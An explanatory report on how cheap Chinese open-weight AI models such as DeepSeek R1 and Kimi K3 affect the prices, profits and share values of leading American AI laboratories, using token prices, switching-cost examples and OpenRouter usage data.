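# Could a foreign rival's cheap AI model cut the value of leading AI companies, and what would that do to the economy?

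## What a cheap AI release is, and whose shares it threatens

A foreign rival's cheap AI model can cut the share values of leading AI companies. Two such releases, in January 2025 and July 2026, coincided with large falls. The companies' home country usually loses less than their shareholders do, because much of the money that shareholders no longer expect as profit stays with the people and businesses who buy AI.

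The AI models at issue are large language models, programs that take in text and predict what should come next, which lets them answer questions, write software and do office tasks. A frontier model is one that performs at or near the best level available at the time. Most of the companies that sell frontier models are American, and so are many of the companies that supply them with chips and data centres. The sellers and their suppliers are the incumbents whose value is at stake.

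Most of the evidence comes from two Chinese models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, by the Banca d'Italia economist Taboga (2026), compares them. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model in mathematics and science at less than a tenth of the price, and DeepSeek reported a very small training cost. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 ranked third on a widely followed index of model capability. It cost less than the best American models but was not cheap compared with the wider market.

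### Tokens, weights and where the model runs

Developers charge for the use of a model by the token, a small unit of text such as a word or part of a word. They quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends in. K3 cost $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, so a job with 10,000 tokens of instructions and a 2,000-token answer cost six cents. The same job cost 20 cents on Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time, if both models wrote the same amount.

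A lower price per token may well not mean a lower bill, because models like K3 write out long chains of intermediate reasoning and the customer pays for those tokens too. On a standard set of tests, K3 produced about 130 million tokens, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Taboga therefore puts more weight on the cost of completing the whole set of tests than on posted token prices. Many customers pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant or a coding tool and never see a token price.

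R1 and K3 are also open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions are good. R1 has 671 billion of them and K3 has 2.8 trillion. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that other people can run the model themselves and often adapt it, though the training data and the code behind the model may stay private. Moonshot launched K3 as a service first, with the weights scheduled to follow. Most American laboratories keep the weights of their best models secret and sell only access to the models.

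A customer can use a Chinese model in two ways. One is to pay for the developer's hosted service, which sends the customer's text to computers the developer controls. The other is to run the published weights on the customer's own machines or on rented ones. DeepSeek's licence allows free copying and broad reuse, so when an American company runs R1 in an American data centre, DeepSeek receives nothing and the money goes to whoever owns the chips. The text doesn't reach DeepSeek either, but any flaws hidden in the weights would still be present.

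Running a frontier model on your own hardware is difficult. Even with each of its numbers stored in one byte, K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold, and the user also needs engineers, testing and monitoring. Specialist hosting companies can do this work and sell the output by the token. Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so competition among hosts keeps its price near the cost of renting the chips, regardless of what the original developer would have liked to charge.

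### The layers of the industry

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the AI industry into computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Slightly broader categories are enough to work out who loses value.

| Layer | What it sells | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model laboratories | The use of AI models | Listed: Anthropic, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, and the laboratories inside Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent. Private: OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |
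| Chip designers and makers | Processors, memory, chipmaking machines | Listed: Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, ASML |
| Cloud and data-centre owners | Rented computing | Listed: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Oracle |
| Companies that use AI | Anything from software to banking | Most of the stock market, and many start-ups |

The companies in the bottom row buy what the others make, so most of them benefit from a cheaper model. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 agent on an earlier Kimi model (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*).

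Several companies belong in more than one row. Frost and colleagues found that the big listed American AI companies now operate in three or four of the five layers on average, up from two in the early 2000s. Alphabet, for example, trains its own Gemini models and also rents out computing, so a cheap rival model could hurt one part of the company while bringing business to another. Its share price reflects only the net effect. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies made up 30–40% of the value of all listed American companies outside finance and property trusts.

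Only AI laboratories with listed shares have a public share price that can fall. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to trade on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was the first major American AI laboratory to go public. News coverage described it as the first major AI laboratory to do so, but the Chinese laboratories Zhipu AI (also Z.ai) and MiniMax already had listed shares in July.

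OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for a listing, and O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) put its value at $852 billion. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be public in 2027 if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).

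On both occasions when a Chinese release shook the markets, the two American laboratories that competed with it most directly had no listed shares. Investors who wanted to act on the news had to sell related shares instead, such as those of chip designers or of the big technology companies that own stakes in the laboratories. Anthropic's backers include Amazon and Alphabet, as Taboga points out, while Microsoft and Amazon hold stakes in OpenAI. Many treat SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, as a stand-in for OpenAI. By July 2026, futures contracts on the two laboratories also traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, but Taboga regards them as a weak guide because so few people are allowed to trade them. The next such release will be the first whose effect on Anthropic can be seen in its own share price.

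Contracts also tie the layers together. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Data centre owners will receive all of that money only if Anthropic can keep selling its models at a good price.

### Market value, rent and moat

A company's market capitalization is its share price times its number of shares. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at $97.17 a share, which gave it a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares. The company and its early holders offered 980 million of them, a little over 5%, in the IPO.

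Market value is the share price times the number of shares, but sources do not always count the same shares. On 3 December Anthropic's share price reached a record $118.86. *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 (2026), gave the market value as $1.57 trillion, which was less than on the first day although each share was worth 22% more. That figure implies only about 13 billion shares. One count probably includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, and the other leaves them out. Reported gains and losses in market value are safe to compare only when they use the same share count.

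Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what a company needs to keep supplying its product. Suppose an AI company charges $20 for a million tokens, and $12 would cover the computing, the staff, a share of the training bill and the return its investors could earn elsewhere. The other $8 is rent. If a rival forces the price down to $12, the company can stay in business, but on each million tokens it still sells, that $8 goes to customers instead of shareholders.

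A moat is whatever lets a company keep its customers and its high margins despite competition. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, identifies Claude Code as Anthropic's moat. Customers have built this programming tool deep into their systems for testing and releasing software, and swapping the underlying model would not undo that. The note does not count Anthropic's test scores as a moat, because it estimates that a lead on such tests has a half-life of six to twelve months. If the note is right, Anthropic could keep much of its excess profit even if a rival matched its model.

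### What investors learn when a model is "cheap"

Reports of a cheap model tend to conflate three claims that have different consequences for different companies. The model may have cost little to train, it may cost little to use, or it may show that one more company can supply a model of this quality.

R1 was startling because it reportedly cost so little to train. DeepSeek put the cost of training its base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. A later peer-reviewed account put the computing for R1's reinforcement learning, a late stage in which the model practises on problems and receives a score, at about $294,000. Stanford University estimated that earlier American models had cost far more, at about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If a frontier model needs so little computing, companies that sell chips have the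 most to lose, because investors had valued them on the expectation of enormous orders for years to come. Owners of half-built data centres are in a similar position. The leading AI laboratories could train their next models for less, but so could everyone else, including newcomers whom the expense had kept out.

DeepSeek supplied most of these figures itself, and Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on them. A laboratory that adopts a cheaper training method also need not spend less, because it can put the same budget into a bigger model.

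A model that is cheap to use first affects the AI labs that sell comparable models. They have to cut their prices or give customers a reason to pay more. It is uncertain whether chip designers would gain or lose, because each answer takes less computing but customers ask for more answers when they are cheap.

A low price does not prove a low cost. A developer may charge little because it runs the model efficiently, because it accepts thin margins to win customers, or because the state helps to pay for its computers. Chinese support for AI companies includes state-guided investment funds and vouchers for computing power, and Taboga warns that the available information is not enough to separate the three explanations cleanly. The difference matters to holders of chip shares because only greater efficiency means fewer chips per answer. Open weights allow a partial check. If unrelated hosting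 companies can offer the same model at a similar price without losing money, the model really is cheap to run.

A release can instead add another credible supplier without any fall in costs. This doesn't reduce demand for chips and may increase it, because the newcomer needs its own. It threatens companies that sell a near-frontier model and little else, because their customers gain an alternative. Taboga interprets K3 this way. K3's token prices were under a third of Fable 5's but well above those of several slightly weaker models, and Moonshot made no claim about training costs comparable to DeepSeek's. The steepest share-price falls that week were at other Chinese laboratories, as one would expect if investors saw K3 as a new competitor rather than a new technology.

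Gordon, writing for *Fortune* the day after the launch, reported instead that investors took K3 as a blow to the belief that American companies could hold their lead by outspending Chinese ones on computing. This is much closer to the worry about R1, and it would threaten chip designers as well as laboratories. The prices fit Taboga's reading better, though different investors may well have sold for different reasons. Chip shares fell after the launch, but they were already selling off, so their fall doesn't show which reading is right.

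## How a cheaper rival lowers incumbents' prices and profits

A customer who can get similar work from two models will pay only so much extra for the incumbent's. The highest price the incumbent can charge is

rival's price + value of the incumbent's better quality + cost of switching

with each term in dollars for the same piece of work. At any higher price the customer saves money by leaving.

Suppose an insurer uses an incumbent's model to check 10,000 claims a month, and a rival offers to do the work for $0.50 a claim. The rival's model gets 8% of claims wrong, while the incumbent's gets 5% wrong. Each mistake costs the insurer $10 in staff time, so the incumbent's model is worth an extra $0.30 a claim. Switching would cost $24,000 in engineers' time, or $0.20 a claim spread over a year. The incumbent can therefore charge up to $1.00 a claim. If it was charging $1.50, it would have to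 cut its price by a third to keep the customer.

The ceiling on the incumbent's price falls by $0.10 if the rival cuts its price by $0.10. It falls by $0.30 if the rival keeps its price the same but its next model makes no more mistakes than the incumbent's. K3 could therefore put pressure on American prices without being especially cheap.

Mistakes cost some customers more than others, so the most an incumbent can charge varies by customer. At an engineering firm where a mistake costs $1,000, the same difference in accuracy is worth $30 a document, and the rival's price hardly matters. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* models this situation. In it, customers who get little value from AI move to the cheap open model, while those who get a lot stay with the premium one. The incumbent's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between.

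### Why published weights keep the rival's price low

A developer that keeps its weights secret can sell cheaply until it has won customers and then raise the price. This is much harder with an open-weight model, because other companies can sell access to the same model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The number of companies hosting models there rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 late that year, and some open models had more than 20 hosts. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same test scores.

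Hosts' margins appear modest. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared 2024 prices for two sizes of Meta's open Llama 3 model with the cost of running them, and hosts seemed to charge less than twice what the chips cost to rent. But competition is far from perfect. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charged widely different prices for the same model, and faster service seems to explain only part of the difference.

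Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public, because copies sit on machines that the developer doesn't control. R1 also came with the permissive MIT licence, as Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) note in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*. Other companies could therefore keep selling access to R1 even if DeepSeek raised the price of its own service or kept its next model secret. This makes work of R1's quality unlikely to become more expensive unless chips do.

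As incumbents' best models improve, their advantage over R1 grows, and so does the amount incumbents can charge above R1's price. Frontier prices therefore stay under pressure only as long as rivals keep releasing models close to the frontier.

### The cost of a finished task

R1 was an extreme case by token price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. The ratio for input tokens was the same.

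The price gap between K3 and its American competitors was much smaller. It shrinks further if one compares the cost of doing the same work, as Taboga does by comparing how much it costs to run each model through the same suite of tests.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the test suite | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
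| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3's tokens cost 70% less than Fable 5's, but the tests cost only 57% less because K3 wrote more. Its output tokens cost 50% less than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests cost only 29% less. K3 was more than three times as expensive to run as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI, or Grok 4.5, an American model. It was also the slowest of the six models.

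These figures are the cost of attempting the tests, whether or not the model passed them. If a customer can spot failures and try again, the average cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per finished task. One that costs $1.50 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs $1.67 per finished task, so it is cheaper even before counting the time people spend checking failed work.

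Headline prices are an even worse guide to the cost of coding agents, programs that work through a long job in many steps. At each step the agent resends the whole conversation to the model, and model developers charge a much lower "cached" rate for text the model has already processed. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that cached text accounts for 96–99% of coding agents' token costs. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it kept Fable 5's headline input and output prices but cut the cached rate by 75%. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70–75% cheaper to use for coding.

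Customers can also divide a job between models. Cursor, which makes coding tools, calculated what it would cost to build a web browser from scratch. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for everything would cost a little over $10,000, while splitting the work between Cursor's own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 would cost $1,339, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor sells Composer, so it benefits from publicising the comparison. Still, an incumbent can clearly lose a good deal of revenue from customers who keep its expensive model only for the hard parts.

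### From lower prices to lower profits

Suppose an incumbent has revenue of 100. It spends 30 on costs that vary with use and 50 on computing that it must pay for whether or not anyone uses it, which leaves 20 in profit. Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments are an example of the second kind of cost.

If the company cuts its price by 10% and customers buy the same amount as before, revenue falls from 100 to 90, costs stay at 80, and profit halves from 20 to 10. But customers will probably buy more. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

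| After a 10% price cut | Volume | Revenue | Variable cost | Committed cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume unchanged | 100 | 90 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Elasticity 0.7 | 107 | 96.3 | 32.1 | 50 | 14.2 |
| Elasticity 1 | 110 | 99 | 33 | 50 | 16 |
| Elasticity 1.5, spare capacity | 115 | 103.5 | 34.5 | 50 | 19 |
| Elasticity 1.5, no spare capacity | 115 | 103.5 | 34.5 | 57.5 | 11.5 |

If elasticity is one, revenue stays roughly the same, but profit still falls because the extra tokens cost money to produce. Profit stays near 20 only if elasticity is about 1.5 or higher and the company has idle computing capacity. If the company has to contract for more computing in proportion to the extra use, profit falls to 11.5, almost as low as if the price cut had attracted no new business.

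Extra sales can't make up for a price cut that takes the price below variable cost. If a company charges 100 for work that costs 30 to deliver, an 80% cut would leave it taking in 20, and every extra customer would add to its loss. A company can afford such a cut only if its variable costs have also fallen or were already very low.

Sometimes the incumbent earns more by keeping its price and losing some customers. If it loses 10% of its volume at the old price, revenue also falls to 90, but variable costs fall by 3, so profit is 13 instead of 10. With these numbers, a 10% price cut is worth making only if the company would otherwise lose more than about 14% of its business.

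### How much more customers buy when prices fall

Most measured elasticities are close to or below one. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sold the same open model on the same day at different prices. A host whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.1% more tokens. Much of this difference came from customers switching hosts, in some cases because OpenRouter's software automatically picked the cheaper one. If every host had cut its price together, the response would have been substantially smaller. Likewise, an incumbent that cuts prices at the same time as its competitors gains only from growth in total use.

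Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared models on OpenRouter, adjusting for capability, and estimated a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 for the typical model. This may be too low, because customers will look less sensitive to price than they are if expensive models have advantages that tests don't capture. An elasticity below one would also mean that developers could earn more by raising prices, which is odd if they are trying to maximise profit. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, also describes overall demand as inelastic, though cheap models draw heavy use from hobbyists and routine automated work.

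Customers may respond more strongly over a year or two, as they find new uses for AI. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which resells access to many models. By October 2026 the price per token there had fallen to 43% of its April level, yet total spending had risen, so use must have more than doubled. Models also improved a great deal in those six months, which may have led customers to buy more. In the short run, an elasticity between 0.7 and 1.1 would cut the profit in the example from 20 to between 14 and 17.

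### Whether incumbents cut prices after a rival's release

In early February 2025, Mercer and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had cut prices twice in the days since R1's release and had released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. But Zhang and colleagues found that, across the market, the posted prices of models already on sale barely changed in the eight weeks after R1's release. This is normal for closed models, which, weighted by use, changed price in 0.9% of weeks in Demirer and colleagues' data, compared with 10.5% for open models.

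An incumbent's model usually keeps its price but loses business to new models that offer more for the money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year, almost entirely through new releases. A frontier model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within twelve weeks, and newer models from other developers take about four fifths of what it loses.

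A model can lose market share without losing much revenue. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of the year was earning only 8% less in dollars. OpenRouter's customers also switch unusually easily, and large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly.

In the summer of 2026, incumbents cut the prices of models only weeks old. On 30 July, two weeks after K3's launch, OpenAI took 80% off GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, and 20% off the mid-range Terra. It did not change the price of Sol, the most powerful version, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported. In August, Anthropic dropped a planned 50% price rise for Claude Sonnet 5, and Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the price of its previous version, according to Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026), a commentary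 on a Chinese business site. On 21 August, OpenAI cut Sol's price too, from $5 for input and $30 for output to $4 and $20. Sol's replacement, released a month later, cost half the reduced price.

A *Financial Times* report, cited by 최 (2026) in *미국 AI 기업들, 사용료 파격 인하…중국산 저가 공세에 '맞불'*, attributed the price cuts to competition from cheap Chinese models. K3 can account for only part of this. On 15 June, a month before K3's launch, Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) was already describing a wave of price cuts as businesses unhappy with their AI bills turned to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. Even before its 80% cut, Luna cost $1 for input and $6 for output, less than K3's $3 and $15.

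DeepSeek is a much more likely reason for that cut. Its V4 Flash model went on sale in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Woolf points to OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, on which Luna at its old price would have compared poorly with another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. The August cut to Sol could well have been a response to K3, because it brought the two models' prices close together. But it could also have been a response to Anthropic's Opus 5, released on 24 July at $5 for input and $25 for output. Woolf thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly responding to each other that summer.

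In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI instead attributed the July price cuts to efficiency gains. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on its developer forum, lists a 20% reduction in serving costs and an improvement of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. If the two gains multiply, the cost of a token falls by about 30%. That would cover the 20% cut to Terra but much less than the 80% cut to Luna, so most of the Luna cut probably came out of OpenAI's margin or earlier savings.

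### How long the rival can keep its price low

A low price can last if it comes from efficient engineering. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a 63-fold gap between the training costs of American and Chinese developers but no significant difference in what they paid for each unit of computation. Du concludes that Chinese models are cheaper to train because their designs need less computation, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that both groups paid the same. Lower training costs only partly reach customers. In Du's data, a 1% lower training cost is associated with a price about 0.4% lower.

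Cheap electricity may also help Chinese developers charge less. The economist Dean Baker, a long-standing sceptic of American technology valuations, wrote in *Chinese AI Seems to Be Jumping Ahead* that electricity in China costs on average less than half as much as in the United States. But an American host that runs a Chinese model pays American electricity prices. If it can match the developer's price without losing money, the model's low price doesn't depend on cheap Chinese electricity.

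Outsiders don't know how much public subsidies lower the price of a Chinese lab's tokens. But once a model's weights are public, an unrelated host in Virginia can set a price that doesn't depend on the subsidy, because subsidizing DeepSeek's own computers doesn't lower that host's costs. The subsidy still affects whether the lab can afford to train its next model and give that away too.

Little is known about how much money the laboratories lose. Huxiu puts the gross margin on Chinese developers' model services at 20–40%. If that is right, they charge more than it costs to run the models. But gross margin leaves out the cost of research, training and most of the staff. A laboratory with a 30% gross margin has 30 cents of each dollar of sales to cover those costs, and it could easily be losing money overall. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and don't publish full accounts. In the days after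 K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly pursuing a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, and a prospectus would have to show its losses.

Some developers don't need to make money from the model itself. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all publish the weights of good models, and they also sell cloud computing, hardware or large consumer services. If free models lead companies to rent Alibaba's servers, Alibaba can afford to keep giving models away as long as the extra rental income covers the cost of training. Moonshot has far fewer other products to sell, so it has a stronger reason to raise its prices or stop publishing weights.

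Chinese prices have begun to rise. K3's output tokens cost more than three times as much as its predecessor's, and in August 2026 DeepSeek warned of large increases, according to Huxiu. Zhang and colleagues record that DeepSeek raised the promotional launch price of V4 Flash the same month, once developers had adopted it. At least part of the discount was therefore temporary. Huxiu interprets the increases as a shift from winning users to charging sustainable prices, at a time when Chinese companies need money for computing. Moonshot also had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model.

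### Baker's car comparison

Baker (2026), in *China's AI Bubble Burst*, argues that American AI companies can't win this competition. He compares them to carmakers charging $50,000 when Chinese cars that are nearly as good cost $5,000, and says few people would buy the American cars. He likens a small lead in performance to a top speed of 120 miles an hour instead of 110, which almost no driver will use. Baker says the great majority of uses don't need a frontier model, so businesses will buy either Chinese models or American ones at steep discounts. He assumes that better quality and the cost of switching add almost nothing to the price ceiling, so the incumbent can charge only about as much as the rival.

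Usage data support the claim that most work doesn't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on an index where the best available model scored above 0.7 in December 2025. The average score of the models used was 0.32 for translation and 0.37 for trivia. Baker writes in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28* (2026) that Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter had passed 60% by early July 2026.

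Token counts understate the money at stake for the best models, though, because they cost more per token. Programming makes up about half of the classified tokens on OpenRouter, and capability matters most there. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies a model's use relative to the alternatives by about 20 in programming, but by less than 2 in trivia.

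A difference in model quality that nobody would notice in a single answer can matter a great deal in a long job. An agent doing a long programming job may have to get 50 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. The difference matters less if the agent can catch and repair its own mistakes.

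Baker's prices are also more extreme than the market's. R1 was at least ten times cheaper than o1-preview, and DeepSeek's cheapest models are at least ten times cheaper than Fable, but those models are not as good as the best American ones. K3 came much closer in quality, but completing the test suite with it cost 43% as much as with Fable 5, equivalent to a $21,500 car in Baker's comparison. Customers who want something cheaper and slightly worse can also buy an American model. Grok 4.5 cost less to run than GLM-5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

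That last point helps American companies keep their customers but does much less for their profits. Baker expected American models to survive by selling at sharp discounts, and they now do so for simple work. His argument is much weaker for long programming jobs, where customers still have good reason to pay for the most reliable model.

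## What keeps customers with the incumbents

Customers also stay with incumbents for reasons other than reliability on long jobs. In the summer of 2025, many businesses paid for closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, even when an open-weight model scored higher on tests and cost less. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured this preference using prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025.

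Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. They cost roughly six times as much per token as open models, which scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on GPQA (75% versus 67%) and cost less ($0.18 versus $2.00 per million tokens).

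### The $25 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue put a dollar value on this pattern with a simulation. For each week from June to August 2025, they took each closed model on OpenRouter and looked for an open model that beat it on a given test and also cost less. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it and counted the price difference as a saving. Otherwise they moved none. Moving a million tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, for example, would save $1.82.

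Savings ranged from 57% to 80% of spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%, depending on the test and on whether the replacement was the best, the cheapest or the best-value open model. Nagle and Yue applied the median to the whole market for direct access to models, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025 by extrapolating from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. This gave savings of $24.8 billion, which MIT Sloan reported as $25 billion a year. Other ways of sizing the market gave totals as high as $48.3 billion.

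Switching might not have left customers $25 billion better off. If a bank picked GPT-4.1 because OpenAI would accept legal liability, moving to Qwen would save the bank money, but it would lose that protection. Nagle and Yue treat the figure as the implicit value of everything their price and test data leave out, and they can't separate good reasons for staying from ignorance of the alternatives. The simulation also holds prices fixed, although closed developers would surely cut theirs before losing so much business. Customers could have had some of the saving without open models, because newer closed models were also better and cheaper than many of the old ones. The estimate is still a useful rough measure of how much more incumbents could charge because of switching costs and qualities the tests missed.

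### OpenRouter a year later

By July 2026 the situation on OpenRouter was very different. Taboga tracked the closed models of the four leading American labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four US laboratories' closed models (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
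| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' volume grew nearly fortyfold while their share fell by almost two thirds. R1 came out in the first of these weeks, and a year later the laboratories' share had hardly changed. Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, when their volume almost tripled but everyone else's grew about sixteenfold, so most of the new business went elsewhere.

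Taboga's 23% and Nagle and Yue's 80% measure different things, so the difference between them is not the share that closed models lost. Nagle and Yue's figure covers all closed models and is an average over several months. Taboga looked at single weeks and counted only four companies' closed models, so the other 77% includes other developers' closed models as well as the open models that OpenAI and Google give away. A figure from Tunguz, a technology investor, is closer to Nagle and Yue's definition. In June 2026, closed models had 30.9% of the tokens that could be sorted into open and closed. By these two figures, their share fell from about 80% to about 31% in roughly a year, which is still a very large shift.

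Revenue probably shifted much less than token use did. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, their 31% of tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market, handling at most about 1% of it by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Its data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions, companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and companies that run open models on their own machines. Its customers switch models more readily than most, though the American companies among them seem slower to move to Chinese models. From early February to early July 2026, Chinese models processed between 30% and 46% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter each week, according to a CNBC report excerpted by Human Progress. Baker's figure for all OpenRouter customers was over 60%.

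Anthropic's own customer figures are much better for the incumbents. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026. This means that customers from a year earlier, counting those who had left as spending zero, were together spending about nine times as much. Such a combined figure can hide many departures, particularly because Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. But a company losing customers in large numbers would be very unlikely to report retention this high.

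### The software around the model

Complementary assets are the things customers need besides the model itself, and many of them are software. A coding agent, for example, needs a program called a harness, which writes the instructions, calls the model repeatedly, runs the code the model produces and handles failures. A model's knowledge also stops when its training ends, so answering a question about today's prices or a newly amended law requires a search system that finds the right document and adds it to the model's input. When a rival publishes its model's weights, customers don't get a harness or search system with them.

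Claude Code is the most valuable example. PitchBook credits it with 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies, but warns that depending so heavily on one product is a risk if companies start to spread their work across specialised tools.

Customers' familiarity with a piece of software protects the company that owns it, which may not be the company that trained the model. When Cursor built its Composer 2 agent on a Kimi model, programmers could start using a model of Chinese origin without leaving the tool they already knew. The more customers reach AI through independent tools like Cursor, the less this familiarity protects the AI laboratories.

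Taboga compares the situation to the spread of free, open-source software from the 1990s. Companies with skilled engineers used the free programs directly, while many others kept paying for a finished system with support. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, later sold it as part of its cloud service. Businesses that owned the infrastructure or the customer relationship benefited from free software, but those whose main product now had a free substitute could lose a lot. By this analogy, Google is safer than a laboratory that earns most of its money from access to its models. Taboga acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because open-weight models come from companies that spend heavily on training them and release them for strategic reasons.

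### Switching costs

Someone who leaves a chat assistant loses their saved conversations and the information it has stored about their preferences. A business that switches has more to redo, because its engineers have set up permissions and connections to databases, adjusted their instructions to suit one model and written tests to check that model's output.

Whether switching models is worth the work depends mostly on the size of the discount. Suppose a company spends $3 million a year on an incumbent's model and would need $500,000 of engineers' time to switch. A rival that costs a tenth as much would save it $2.7 million a year, enough to recover the switching cost in about ten weeks. A rival that is 29% cheaper, as K3 was than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test suite, would save $870,000 a year, and recovering the cost would take about seven months. By then some other model might be the better buy.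 Switching costs therefore protect incumbents much better against a competitor like K3 than against DeepSeek's cheapest models.

The American start-up Lindy is a case of the second kind. It has about 25 employees, and its Anthropic bill had grown larger than its payroll. In June 2026 its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that it had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which he described as ten times cheaper, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). He said the move had saved millions of dollars. But The Decoder reported that Crivello also said Lindy would go back if Anthropic cut its prices, so Lindy is no more loyal to DeepSeek than it was to Anthropic.

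Larger companies have been more cautious. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-July that Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting with Chinese models for their daily operations, and that DoorDash had praised a Moonshot model for its quality and cost. Later that month, Fortune (2026) named the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the companies switching to save money. None of these reports shows how much of their work these companies moved. Many may just have added a cheap model for routine tasks, which costs far less than replacing the incumbent everywhere.

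PitchBook seems to go too far in arguing that switching costs, unlike leads on tests, don't fade with time. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter already remove part of the work of switching, and coding agents may well make the rest easier. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* was less confident than PitchBook. He listed deep integration with customers among the hurdles Anthropic faces, along with securing enough computing and keeping customers' trust.

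### Computing capacity

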